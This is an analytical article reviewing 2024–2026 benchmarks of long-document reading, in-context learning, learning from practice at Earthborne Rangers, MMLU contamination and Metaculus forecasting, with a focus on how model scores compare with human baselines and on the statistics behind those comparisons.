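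The experiment used four needles, each placed at four depths in text from books, for 16 cases at each length. The texts ran from 10,000 to a million characters, or roughly 2,500 to 250,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt asked for the answer alone. The longest texts exceeded Claude Sonnet 4.5's context window.

| Model | Question | 10,000 characters | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
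|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Direct | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | Indirect | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Direct | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Indirect | 69 | 81 | 69 | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | Indirect | 100 | 100 | 88 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Direct | 100 | 100 | 75 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Indirect | 88 | 81 | 38 | – |

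One case changes a score by about six points, so only large differences mean much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly got worse as the text got longer, especially on indirect questions. Gemini 3 Flash did not. It missed five of the 16 indirect questions in a text of a few pages and three in a text of a million characters, so its difficulty was with the questions themselves.

The ban on explanations also lowered the scores. Banerjee and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for the answer and supporting line numbers with one that allowed up to three sentences of reasoning. On indirect questions, every model scored higher with the reasoning prompt, by 27 points on average. The average gain was 12 points when the reasoning prompt also asked for line numbers.

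The indirect questions join a fact in the text to one the model learned in training. A separate test put both facts in the text. For example, one line names the company that launched a fitness band, and another gives the place where that company is based. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% on these questions at every length up to a million characters. The surrounding lines were unrelated facts, which made the relevant ones stand out. Joining two facts was therefore easy for these models, and the harder part was noticing that a sentence was relevant when its wording didn't show it.

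Real documents were harder. On 50 questions that needed two to four facts from different news articles, in texts averaging 241,000 characters, GPT-5 answered 86% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 82% and Gemini 3 Flash 78%. But they gave a correct answer and cited every required line only 28%, 8% and 28% of the time, respectively. Some uncited lines may have been unnecessary, since news articles repeat one another. Even so, a reader who checked only the cited lines would often miss part of the evidence for the answer.

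All four models in the table date from 2025, so their scores don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### Why length alone predicts difficulty poorly

*Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) examines why questions about the same long document can differ greatly in difficulty. The researchers built LURCH, a benchmark of 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, including financial reports, novels, scientific articles and computer code. The texts contain 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, with a median of 103,000. The researchers removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the text.

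They measured three properties of each question. Evidence scope is the share of the text that the answer depends on, and evidence dispersion is how widely that evidence is scattered:

scope = S / L

dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

L is the length of the text in tokens, S is the number of tokens of evidence, and H is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

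Suppose a 40,000-token lease gives the notice period in one 200-token clause and the end date in another, and the shortest passage containing both is 30,000 tokens long. The scope is 400 / 40,000, or 1%, and the dispersion is 29,600 / 39,600, or 0.75. The depth is two because the solver must find both facts, in either order, before counting back from the end date.

In LURCH, the median scope is only 0.66%. About 11% of the questions have all their evidence in one block, and 65% have a depth of two or more.

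Qin and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B three times on every question. The models averaged about 85%. The researchers then used a regression to estimate the effect of each property while holding the other properties, the source and the model constant. The table shows the estimated change in score when a property rises from its 25th to its 75th percentile within a source.

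| Property | Change in score, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Evidence scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |

Each effect is small. The overall effect of depth is diluted by eight sources in which depth varied too little to measure its effect this way. In the other nine sources, the effect was 3.0 points, the largest of the four.

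Length also mattered more when the evidence was scattered. The same increase in length lowered scores by 2.0 points on questions with high dispersion and by 1.1 points on questions with low dispersion. The paper calls the decline with scattered evidence sharp, which seems too strong when the two declines differ by less than one point.

The effects of these properties add up, however. On questions in the lowest third for both scope and dispersion, models scored 3.6 points above their average for the same source, and on questions in the highest third for both, they scored 2.9 points below it. They did worst on questions that combined scattered evidence with deep reasoning, at 8.0 points below average. Most of these questions came from SciTrek, which involves counting and comparing across scientific articles. Without SciTrek, depth made almost no difference to scores on questions with scattered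 evidence, so the result may be specific to that kind of task.

A text's length alone was a poor predictor of scores, reducing the prediction error by 0.6% compared with predicting the average every time. The source alone reduced the error by 4.5%. Combining the source, the model, the length and all three properties reduced it by 6.4%, so most of what makes a question hard is still unexplained.

LURCH's design probably understates some effects. Every text has at least 32,000 tokens, so the benchmark can't detect a decline that occurs in shorter texts. For sources that didn't already mark the evidence, the researchers kept a question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly three times from the evidence alone, which removed many questions that need difficult reasoning. The two language models that mapped the reasoning steps assigned the same depth to only 65.6% of the questions, and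 errors in measuring depth usually make its effect look smaller. However, the study only observed existing questions, so other differences between them could explain part of the results.

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which were not among the four models, on questions about PDF documents. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.7% with only the relevant pages and 79.1% with every page. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 80.2% to 75.4%, and that of the older Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.0% to 56.0%. Irrelevant pages seem to reduce the newer models' scores much less. This is indirect evidence about bounded text tasks, because the pages were images and the system processed documents of more than eight pages in batches before combining the findings.

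### Near misses in a list of words

PredicateLongBench, a benchmark introduced in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, July 2026), shows how much a task's difficulty can change when the length of the text stays the same. Jain and Velingker gave models lists of about 26,000 random eight-letter strings (128,000 tokens) and asked for five in a row that were in alphabetical order. Each list contained only one such run. Some lists also contained eight near misses, which were runs of five with one pair swapped. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each model's high reasoning setting.

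| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find it with eight near misses grouped around it | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Find the longest run, without being told its length | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find the run of five with eight near misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Scattering the near misses instead of grouping them reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 98% to 1%, although the text's length and the number of near misses stayed the same. Jain and Velingker suggest that grouping them creates a distinctive region that the model can find and then check carefully.

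These scores partly reflect a limit of 16,000 output tokens, including reasoning. The models failed mainly by running out of tokens. With 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%. It fell to 10% when the list held 60,000 shorter strings in the same number of input tokens, because there were more places to search. So a low score may mean that a model couldn't finish the search within the limit, even if it could check any single run.

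Jain and Velingker report no human scores. A person who spent one second on each pair of neighbouring strings would need about seven hours to check the list. But if she worked through it in order, she would only have to keep track of the current run, and eight near misses would barely slow her down. The task is therefore a promising way to look for a gap between models and people, provided that neither may write a program, since a few lines of code would solve it.

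### Studies that measured readers

There are no human scores for LURCH or the NoLiMa-based tests either, so any gap from people on these benchmarks is an assumption. A model's decline with length isn't evidence of a gap, because people also lose track of details in long texts. A comparison needs scores for both at both lengths:

D = (M_short − M_long) − (H_short − H_long)

where M is the model's score and H the human one. If D is positive, length hurts the model more than it hurts people. A model that falls from 95% to 85% while people fall from 90% to 70% has a D of −10 points. It declines, but people decline more, and it is ahead at both lengths.

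#### Claims about whole novels

The clearest measured gap between models and people comes from NoCha, a test based on 67 novels (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024, *One Thousand and One Pairs*). Almost all the novels came out in 2023 or 2024, so models were unlikely to have learned about them in training. Readers of the novels wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, with one true and one false claim about the same event in each pair. In an invented example, one claim might state that Mara burned the letter before her brother came home, and the other that she burned it after. The model was given the whole book with one claim at a time, and it scored only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

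In a sample of 121 pairs, 12% needed only a sentence or two of the book, 40% a longer passage and 48% the whole book. On average, models got 59.8% of the pairs right when the pairs needed only a sentence or two, and 41.6% when the pairs needed the whole book.

The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of its pairs right. Claude 3 Opus got 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%, and no model with downloadable weights did better than guessing. GPT-4 Turbo scored 40.2%, though an earlier version had scored 100% on a simple needle test at 128,000 tokens.

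To measure human performance, the researchers hired a new reader for each of six books, choosing people who had already read the book. These readers judged 148 of 152 individual claims correctly, or 97.4%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, which are for pairs of claims. If the 152 claims formed 76 complete pairs, the four mistakes fell in two to four of them, so the readers got both claims right in 95% to 97% of pairs. That is about 40 points higher than GPT-4o's score. Six readers are a small sample, but the gap is much too large for the sample size to explain.

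The gap applies to models from 2024, which could write at most 800 tokens per claim, including their reasoning. Current models can write many thousands. NoCha's human baseline is still useful, but anyone who uses it to claim that human readers outperform GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 is assuming that the gap has lasted.

#### Experts with 15 minutes

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, about texts of 8,000 to two million words. The texts include legal documents, novels, financial reports and computer code. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%, higher than the human experts' 53.7%. The best model that answered without extended reasoning scored 50.1%.

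The experts could search the documents, but after 15 minutes they were allowed to answer that they didn't know. The median text has 54,000 words, which would take 3.6 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so an expert could read about 7% of it in 15 minutes. The experts' score of 53.7% therefore measures how well educated people can search a long text in a hurry.

The way the researchers chose the questions also lowered the human score, because any question an expert answered correctly within three minutes went back to its writer for revision. Questions that three smaller models all answered correctly went back too, which lowered the models' scores. On questions about several academic papers, the experts scored 22%, less than the 25% expected from guessing, probably because "I don't know" counted as wrong. They scored 89% on questions about long conversations between a user and an AI system.

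Even the four-point lead is uncertain. With 503 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so if the errors are independent, the lead is about 1.3 times its own standard error. LongBench v2 gives no evidence that people are better at these questions, and it can't show how a model compares with someone who has read the document.

#### Smaller human checks

*Ref-Long* (2025) tests whether a model can identify which documents in a long text refer to a given item. Two doctoral students each did 50 of these tasks on texts of about 24,000 tokens, and both got 42 right. GPT-4o and o1 had considerable difficulty. The students took an average of 124 seconds per task. Reading the whole text would have taken about an hour, so they must have skimmed or searched. The study measured a gap between people and models, but it tested only two people, and the models are now old.

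*LongNovel* (2026), which tests how well models spot errors in summaries of novels, reports an agreement of 0.902 between two human annotators. That figure isn't a human baseline, because two people can agree and both be wrong. The annotators also compared a faithful summary with a false one side by side, while the models judged one summary at a time.

### A fair condition for people

The people in NoCha had read the book, while those in LongBench v2 had a search function and a time limit. Either condition can be fair, depending on the claim. A company that wants a model to replace a lawyer who reads every lease in full should compare it with someone who has had time to read the whole document. If the company's staff normally look for an answer in 15 minutes, the comparison should have a time limit too.

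Testing people on long documents is difficult mainly because reading takes so long. The novels in NoCha average 98,600 words, which take about six and a half hours to read. But someone who has read a novel once can judge all of the roughly 15 pairs of claims about it, so a tester can reduce the reading time by asking many questions about few texts. The results then depend more on the choice of texts. If a time limit is unavoidable, the tester could record people's answers after 15 minutes, after an hour and after a full reading, to measure how much of the gap comes from the limit.

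People should also be able to reread the text while they answer. The model has the text in its context window, so a person who has to rely on memory is at a disadvantage, especially if they read the book months earlier. The tester should record when each person read the book and whether they could check it while answering.

It is fair to let people search the text when the claim is about ordinary office work, but search helps more with some questions than others. A search for "brandade" won't find the sentence that says Stuart is vegan. In the longest NoLiMa-based text, a program that ranked passages by matching words had to return 1,061 of 5,671 passages to include the evidence for every indirect question. A person would probably look up brandade and then search for "fish" or "vegan", so access to a dictionary could matter as much as search.

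Models can also be given search tools. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a version of LongBench v2 in which GPT-5.4 received each document as a file and could use tools to work through it. This setup is closer to how the experts worked than one that puts the whole text in the context window, but it tests the harness as well as the model's reading.

It is also reasonable to let people take notes, since a model can write down intermediate findings while it reasons, and a person counting events across 300 pages needs paper to do the same. The tester should give the model and the person the question at the same point, because someone who gets it only after reading couldn't read with it in mind and may have to go through the book again.

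## Tests of learning from supplied text and practice

Most questions about a long document ask for facts stated in it. A manual or rulebook is more demanding because the reader has to act on what it says. After reading the rules of an unfamiliar card game, a person should be able to play a legal turn, and after ten games they should play better than a beginner.

### Knowledge from training and from the prompt

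A model can answer from knowledge it acquired in training or from new material in the prompt. Researchers call learning from the prompt "in-context learning."

Most questions mix the two sources. A model that correctly explains when a tenant may sublet may have worked it out from the lease, or it may be repeating what most leases provide. To separate them, a tester can ask the same questions with and without the text:

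gain = score with the text − score without it

A model that scores 70% with a manual and 65% without it has gained only five percentage points from the manual, and its score mostly reflects what it learned in training. Such a test works best with text that could not have been in any model's training data. Text that contradicts what the model learned also works, such as the rules for a version of chess in which bishops move like knights. A model that follows the ordinary rules will then make illegal moves.

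### A language from one grammar book

In 2023 Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues tested models on translation between English and Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Their test, Machine Translation from One Book, supplied the models with several hundred pages of linguists' reference materials. One person learned the language from the same materials and took the same test.

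The translations were scored from 0 to 100 with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The best model scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, compared with 51.6 and 57.0 for the person.

That lead soon disappeared for translation from English into Kalamang. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could hold the whole book, did this about as well as a person who had learned from the same content. Aycock and colleagues then found that almost all the improvement models got from the book came from its example sentences with their translations, and very little from its explanations of grammar. So a good score on this test doesn't show that a model can learn a rule from reading a description of it. The human comparison is also weak, because a single learner can't represent people in general.

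### CL-bench

In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues extended the idea from one language to many kinds of working document with CL-bench, a benchmark of 1,899 tasks based on 500 texts. Specialists spent about 20 hours on each text and its tasks. They invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, including its precedents, and altered some real material, for example by changing historical events or scientific definitions. For the rest, they used obscure or very recent documents, such as manuals for new products.

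Some tasks require the model to use specialist knowledge from the text, such as how a new financial instrument works. Others require it to follow a set of rules, carry out a procedure, or work out a law from experimental data. The inputs average about 10,400 tokens and the longest is 65,000, so these are clearly bounded text tasks. A model solved less than 1% of the tasks without the texts, so nearly all of a model's score is gain from having them.

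#### All-or-nothing marking

The specialists wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether the answer gives a film's production budget as stated in the source. GPT-5.1 checked every answer against the criteria, and a task counted as solved only if the answer met all of them.

The ten models, all from 2025, solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 came first with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. These figures suggest that models could barely learn from text at all, but the marking rule accounts for much of that impression. If an answer meets each criterion with probability q, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability

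q^16.6

which equals 23.7% when q is 0.92. A model could therefore satisfy 92% of the criteria and still fail three-quarters of the tasks. Errors probably cluster on particular tasks, in which case the true share of satisfied criteria is lower than 92%.

Strict marking also magnifies the marker's mistakes. Human annotators checked a sample of 100 marked answers and judged GPT-5.1's marking more than 90% accurate. But a marker that wrongly rejected 1% of satisfied criteria would fail about 15% of perfect answers.

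#### Typical failures

Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 misapplied part of the text in 61.5% of its failed answers, ignored part of it in 55.3%, and broke formatting instructions in 35.3%. Many answers had more than one of these faults.

One task supplied the documentation for a drone delivery system. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and told the model to use a command that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the documentation contained no such command, but its alternative plan left out the drone's number, the destination and the required request for airspace clearance. It met two of the four criteria.

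Models did worst at inferring laws from data and working inside simulated environments, where they solved 11.8% of the tasks on average. They did much better at interpreting laws and regulations, where every model solved more than 29%. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.1's overall score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

Dou and colleagues didn't test any people. The specialists who wrote the texts already know the answers, and outsiders may lack the background to follow the material. The researchers suggest testing novices in each field and giving them equal study time. This looks feasible for most of the texts, which take about half an hour to read on average. Until someone does it, the models' low scores can't show that people learn better from these texts. A careful novice might also miss one criterion in 17. Scores from 2025 models also don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would perform.

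### Practice at Earthborne Rangers

People also learn by repeating a task. The most closely documented test of whether models do too uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based game in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch AI describes the test in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*, published on 1 July 2026. It wanted a game that was too obscure for models to know from training and that needed little spatial reasoning, a separate weakness of many models.

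The test covers the first five in-game days of a longer campaign and has 21 objectives. An experienced player needs two to four hours for one playthrough. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards, which serves as their health, remaining time and resources. Fatigue, the game's version of damage, removes cards from the top of the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out.

Models received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could keep notes. They played the game 10 or 30 times, knowing that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

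The models made mistakes that practice should correct. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 3.5 for random play and about 0.6 for an expert, so they had fewer than eight rounds a day while the expert had about 15. They also tried few of the 32 broad types of deck, although the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through playthroughs 21 to 24 to reach the scored ones, which wasted four chances to learn.

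Epoch AI also gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives to their results. An expert's notes should have helped more if poor note-taking had been the only problem, so the models were apparently also bad at applying advice. A later guide with step-by-step instructions had a larger effect.

The human baseline in July was one experienced player's recollection of scoring 20 out of 21 in a recent playthrough. The researchers guessed that a newcomer would score between 0 and 8 on a first attempt. The July results therefore showed that models scored far below one expert, but not how they compared with ordinary players.

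#### Compaction and notes

One playthrough produces more text than the harness keeps in the context window, so the harness summarizes it several times per playthrough, whenever the text reaches a set threshold. If a summary omits why a plan failed, the model loses that lesson unless the lesson is also in its notes. A model can therefore play badly because it never understood the failure, didn't record it, or made its notes too cluttered to use.

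In the July experiments, the researchers compacted text at 250,000 tokens. Late that month they raised the threshold to about 90% of each model's context window so that models would keep more of the original text. In August they compared the two settings on five models. The table, from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, shows how much better each model did at the lower threshold. One objective is worth about 4.8 percentage points.

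| Model | Difference in points | Difference in objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

Keeping more text made GPT-5.5 much worse and Claude Fable 5 much better, so no single threshold suits every model. The lower threshold was already the better one for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of threshold can't explain their poor results in July. The lower threshold would have seriously handicapped Claude Fable 5, and Fable models now run at the higher one.

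Generality Labs, an auditing organisation hired by Epoch AI, reviewed the original version of the test on 31 July. By Epoch AI's account, the auditors praised the game's construction but concluded that as a test of continual learning it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting". They found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes.

The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction, and giving them many more playthroughs. The researchers declined the first two because they consider keeping good notes and coping with compaction part of the ability they want to measure. They had already tried 18 playthroughs and later dropped the longer runs, which cost a lot and made little difference.

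Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different questions. A company that wants to know whether a model will improve at a new task when left alone should leave note-taking to the model. A tester who wants to know whether a model *can* learn from practice should remove every obstacle that another harness could remove.

#### The study with 15 people

Between 15 July and 15 August, Epoch AI ran a proper human baseline. It recruited 15 people from its researchers' personal and professional networks, with varying experience of this game and of games in general. Each person could play up to ten times, and only the last two playthroughs counted. Participants could finish early if they declared in advance which two would be scored. They played through a text interface built on the same game engine that the models used, and had almost the same information as the models.

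Pay was $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for a score of at least 10 and a 50% bonus for a score of at least 15. The organisers labelled the lower threshold "better than AI", which suggests that models were then scoring below 10.

Two people dropped out, and the published results exclude them. If they left because they were doing badly, the remaining scores overstate human performance. The sample is also small for estimating a median. Even if the 13 remaining people were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the population median would run from the third-lowest score to the third-highest. The participants had connections to a benchmarking organisation, so they are probably keener on complex games than most adults. This makes them a better reference population for interested players than for people in general.

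#### Two measures of learning

A high score alone doesn't show that someone has learned anything, because they may have started out good at the game. To isolate learning in models, the researchers compared two separate runs:

model's learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a run of ten − best of two in a run of only two

For the short run, the model was told that both playthroughs counted and that it had to score as high as possible immediately. The model can't carry anything over from one run to the other.

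A person who has played the game ten times can't become a beginner again, so the human measure used a single run:

person's learning score = best of the last two playthroughs − best of the first two

The difference matters because people knew that their first two playthroughs wouldn't count. Suppose a player could score 7 by trying for points, but she spends those playthroughs exploring and scores at most 4. If she ends with 12, her learning score is 8 objectives, but the measure used for models would give 5. Epoch AI acknowledges this possible bias and reports that nobody in the transcripts treated the early playthroughs as unimportant. That makes a large bias less likely, though a player can make an honest effort and still take more risks when the score doesn't count.

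A second group of people who played only twice, with both attempts scored, would have allowed the same measure for people and models. That group would have needed many more participants, because experience varied so much among participants.

At the time of the audit, the models' learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero within the margin of error. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the longer run in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. A low learning score is hard to interpret for a strong model, because a model that scores 19 on its first attempts can gain at most two objectives.

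#### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

Scores rose suddenly with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *Benjamin Ou*, an Epoch AI staff page that summarises his reports, the model got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let a player bypass much of the fatigue management and travel planning that make the game hard. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full potential.

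On 22 September the researchers removed the card from the game and the reference materials. They argued that the test should measure how well a model learns the whole game, and that finding one trick is weak evidence of that. Several other strong models did about as well without the card, so their older scores are probably still comparable.

Banning the card makes sense if the aim is to measure broad skill, but it discards some evidence of learning. Working out that one card beats all the others is just what a player might hope to gain from practice, and the best human participant also used that card. The ban also puts models at a disadvantage in the comparison with the best human score, because people played with the card available and models now play without it.

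Since GPT-6 Astra's release, Epoch AI has reported that leading models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human. It doesn't say whether this holds with the card banned. The scores also don't show whether models learn from practice as fast as people do. In July, better models scored higher because they started higher, and some of the rise since then may have the same cause.

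Better notes are probably another cause. Epoch AI has seen more capable models take better notes and get higher learning scores. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra writing what it learned about a game as logical rules in its own shorthand.

### How long a negative claim lasts

In the July report's experiments, three named models didn't improve over ten or 30 playthroughs while keeping their own notes in one simple harness. This result supports a narrower claim than the report's title, which was about AI in general. Epoch AI warned in the report that some fairly straightforward change might bring better results, although quick trials with code execution and two companies' coding harnesses had made no significant difference.

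This caution is necessary because negative results need more evidence than positive ones. If a model improves in one setup, that is enough to show that the model and its harness can learn, but a failure in one setup doesn't show that they would fail in others. Testers can't try every setup, but they can vary the settings most likely to matter, which in this test were the compaction threshold, the notes, the instructions and the number of attempts. A gap that persists across all of these changes deserves much more weight than one measured in a single setup.

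By that standard, July's finding that models were much worse than an expert was fairly secure. Changing the compaction threshold shifted scores by less than three objectives at most, far too little to bring a model that scored below 10 up to the expert's 20. The other negative finding, that models didn't learn, was less secure, because a difference of only a few objectives separates no learning from substantial learning.

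Even the secure finding was out of date within 12 weeks. Results also changed quickly for *Slay the Spire*, a computer card game. By October 2026, leading models won at least 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, according to Chen (2026), in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*. A few months earlier, they could barely beat the game. A claim such as "models don't learn from practice" should therefore include the models' names, the harness and the month of the test. Anyone who repeats the claim after a major release should rerun the test first.

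### Repeated play and the limits of a bounded task

A single turn of *Earthborne Rangers* is a bounded text task because the rules, the state of the game and the relevant cards fit easily in a context window, and the answer is one move. Ten playthroughs are not bounded in the same sense, because the full record can exceed even a million-token window. If the harness compacts the context several times per playthrough, each time at 250,000 tokens, that record runs to several million tokens.

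As in a long ARC-AGI-3 game, the result therefore also depends on what the summaries and notes preserve. People remember much of what happened without writing it down, and may sleep between sessions. Some setups have no human equivalent, such as a newer one in which a model can direct up to four subagents that play different games at the same time.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, criticise testing AI systems as if they did not change after release. A system that keeps notes may get better or worse over time without any change to the model, so a tester has to measure it at several points. For a claim about bounded text tasks, it is simpler to test the use of notes and the writing of notes separately. The tester could give models and people the same rulebook, page of notes and game position, and ask for the next move. In a separate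 task, the tester could give them the record of one short game and ask for notes that would help another player. Each task fits in a context window, and a failure on one of them would show whether the difficulty lies in using experience or in recording it.

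## Contests on new questions

Epoch AI chose an obscure board game for its practice test so that models would have to learn the game instead of remembering it. Most public benchmarks lack this protection because their questions and answers have been online for years, and developers train models on much of the internet. A model whose training data included a question may recall the answer, while a person in the human baseline has to work it out.

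*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) describes four ways this contamination can happen. The training data may include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Developers may also train on practice exercises that resemble the benchmark, and some may add test questions on purpose to raise a score. Filters that remove exact copies miss paraphrases and translations.

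### Detecting contamination in MMLU

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so they look for indirect signs. Reddy and Karmakar tried three methods on the multiple-choice test MMLU, with six models from 2024 and 2025.

Reddy and Karmakar's first method was to match text. They took 513 questions, nine from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and searched the web for each one. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results along with the correct answer, and 13.8% of the questions were flagged. A flagged question is easy to find online, but a model may not have trained on it. They also estimate that contamination raised accuracy by about four percentage points. They did not measure this increase but calculated it by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and an assumed factor of 0.4.

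The second method changed the wording of 100 other questions, which GPT-4o rewrote in two ways. The paraphrased version used different words, and the indirect version also replaced key names with descriptions. For example, "Napoleon" might become "the general who lost at Waterloo". A model that relies on familiar wording should do worse on both versions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

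| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Average | 61.5 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Contamination could explain the average drop of 7.0 points on the indirect version, but so could other causes. The indirect questions may be harder because they add a step, such as working out who lost at Waterloo. GPT-4o may also have changed the meaning of some questions, and it was the only model that clearly did better on its own paraphrases. If people who had never seen MMLU took all three versions and their scores fell by a similar amount, that would point to harder questions. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the paper's results by subject give an average of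 66.0% on the original questions, which would make the drop 11.5 points.

The third method was to hide part of a question and ask the model to restore it. Reddy and Karmakar found that the models reproduced a hidden wrong option exactly in 14.2% of cases and supplied a word hidden from the question in 47.4%. When they counted an option as remembered if at least half of its words matched, 72.5% of questions showed some sign of memorisation.

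That last figure is probably much too high, because a solver can often work out the missing option without having seen the question before. If three of the options are "True, True", "True, False" and "False, True", the fourth is obviously "False, False". Reddy and Karmakar compare the models with random guessing, but running the same test on unpublished questions would be a better control.

DeepSeek-R1's results look like a technical fault. It scored 29.2% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It never restored a hidden option or word exactly, yet it matched at least half of the option's words in 76.6% of cases. Reddy and Karmakar suggest that it had memorized the questions' ideas but not their wording. A simpler explanation is that the software compared the hidden text with a long reply, which would contain many of the right words but never match exactly.

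So MMLU scores may be inflated, but we can't calculate from the study how many points to subtract. It's easier to avoid the problem by testing models on new questions.

### What makes a question new

The answer to a question about the future doesn't exist yet, so no model can have memorised it. An unpublished question is nearly as safe, unless someone has leaked it, for example by pasting it into a chatbot whose developer trains on conversations. A model can't have memorised a question published after its training ended, but it might look up the answer if it has web search.

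A new question can still call for a familiar method. A model that has learned a published calculation may only need to apply it to different numbers, though a specialist would do the same. A question can also be new to only one side. If the model trained on a case that the people have never seen, the model has an advantage.

### Forecasting

Metaculus is an online platform where people give probabilities for future events. It regularly compares AI bots with ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their past accuracy. The bots are programs that typically search for news about a question and use one or more language models to produce a probability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the team of ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round.

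On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

score = 100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened, and h is the probability that the human team gave to it. Suppose the professionals say that an event is 80% likely and the bots say 70%. If it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7 / 0.8), or −13.4. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3 / 0.2), or +40.5. If the true chance is 80%, the bots lose 2.6 points on average, so in the long run the rule favours the more accurate probability. It also punishes overconfidence heavily. A team that gave 1% to something that happened, when the other team gave 20%, would lose 300 points on that question.

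The next table gives the bot team's average score in each round. The last column converts that score into a typical difference between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome.

| Round | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
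| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.5 to 6.0 | 0.3% lower |

The interval for summer 2026 follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, the probability of a gap at least this large if the teams were equally good. The result is a statistical tie, but either team could be several points better. The improvement since 2025 is much more certain than the size of the remaining gap.

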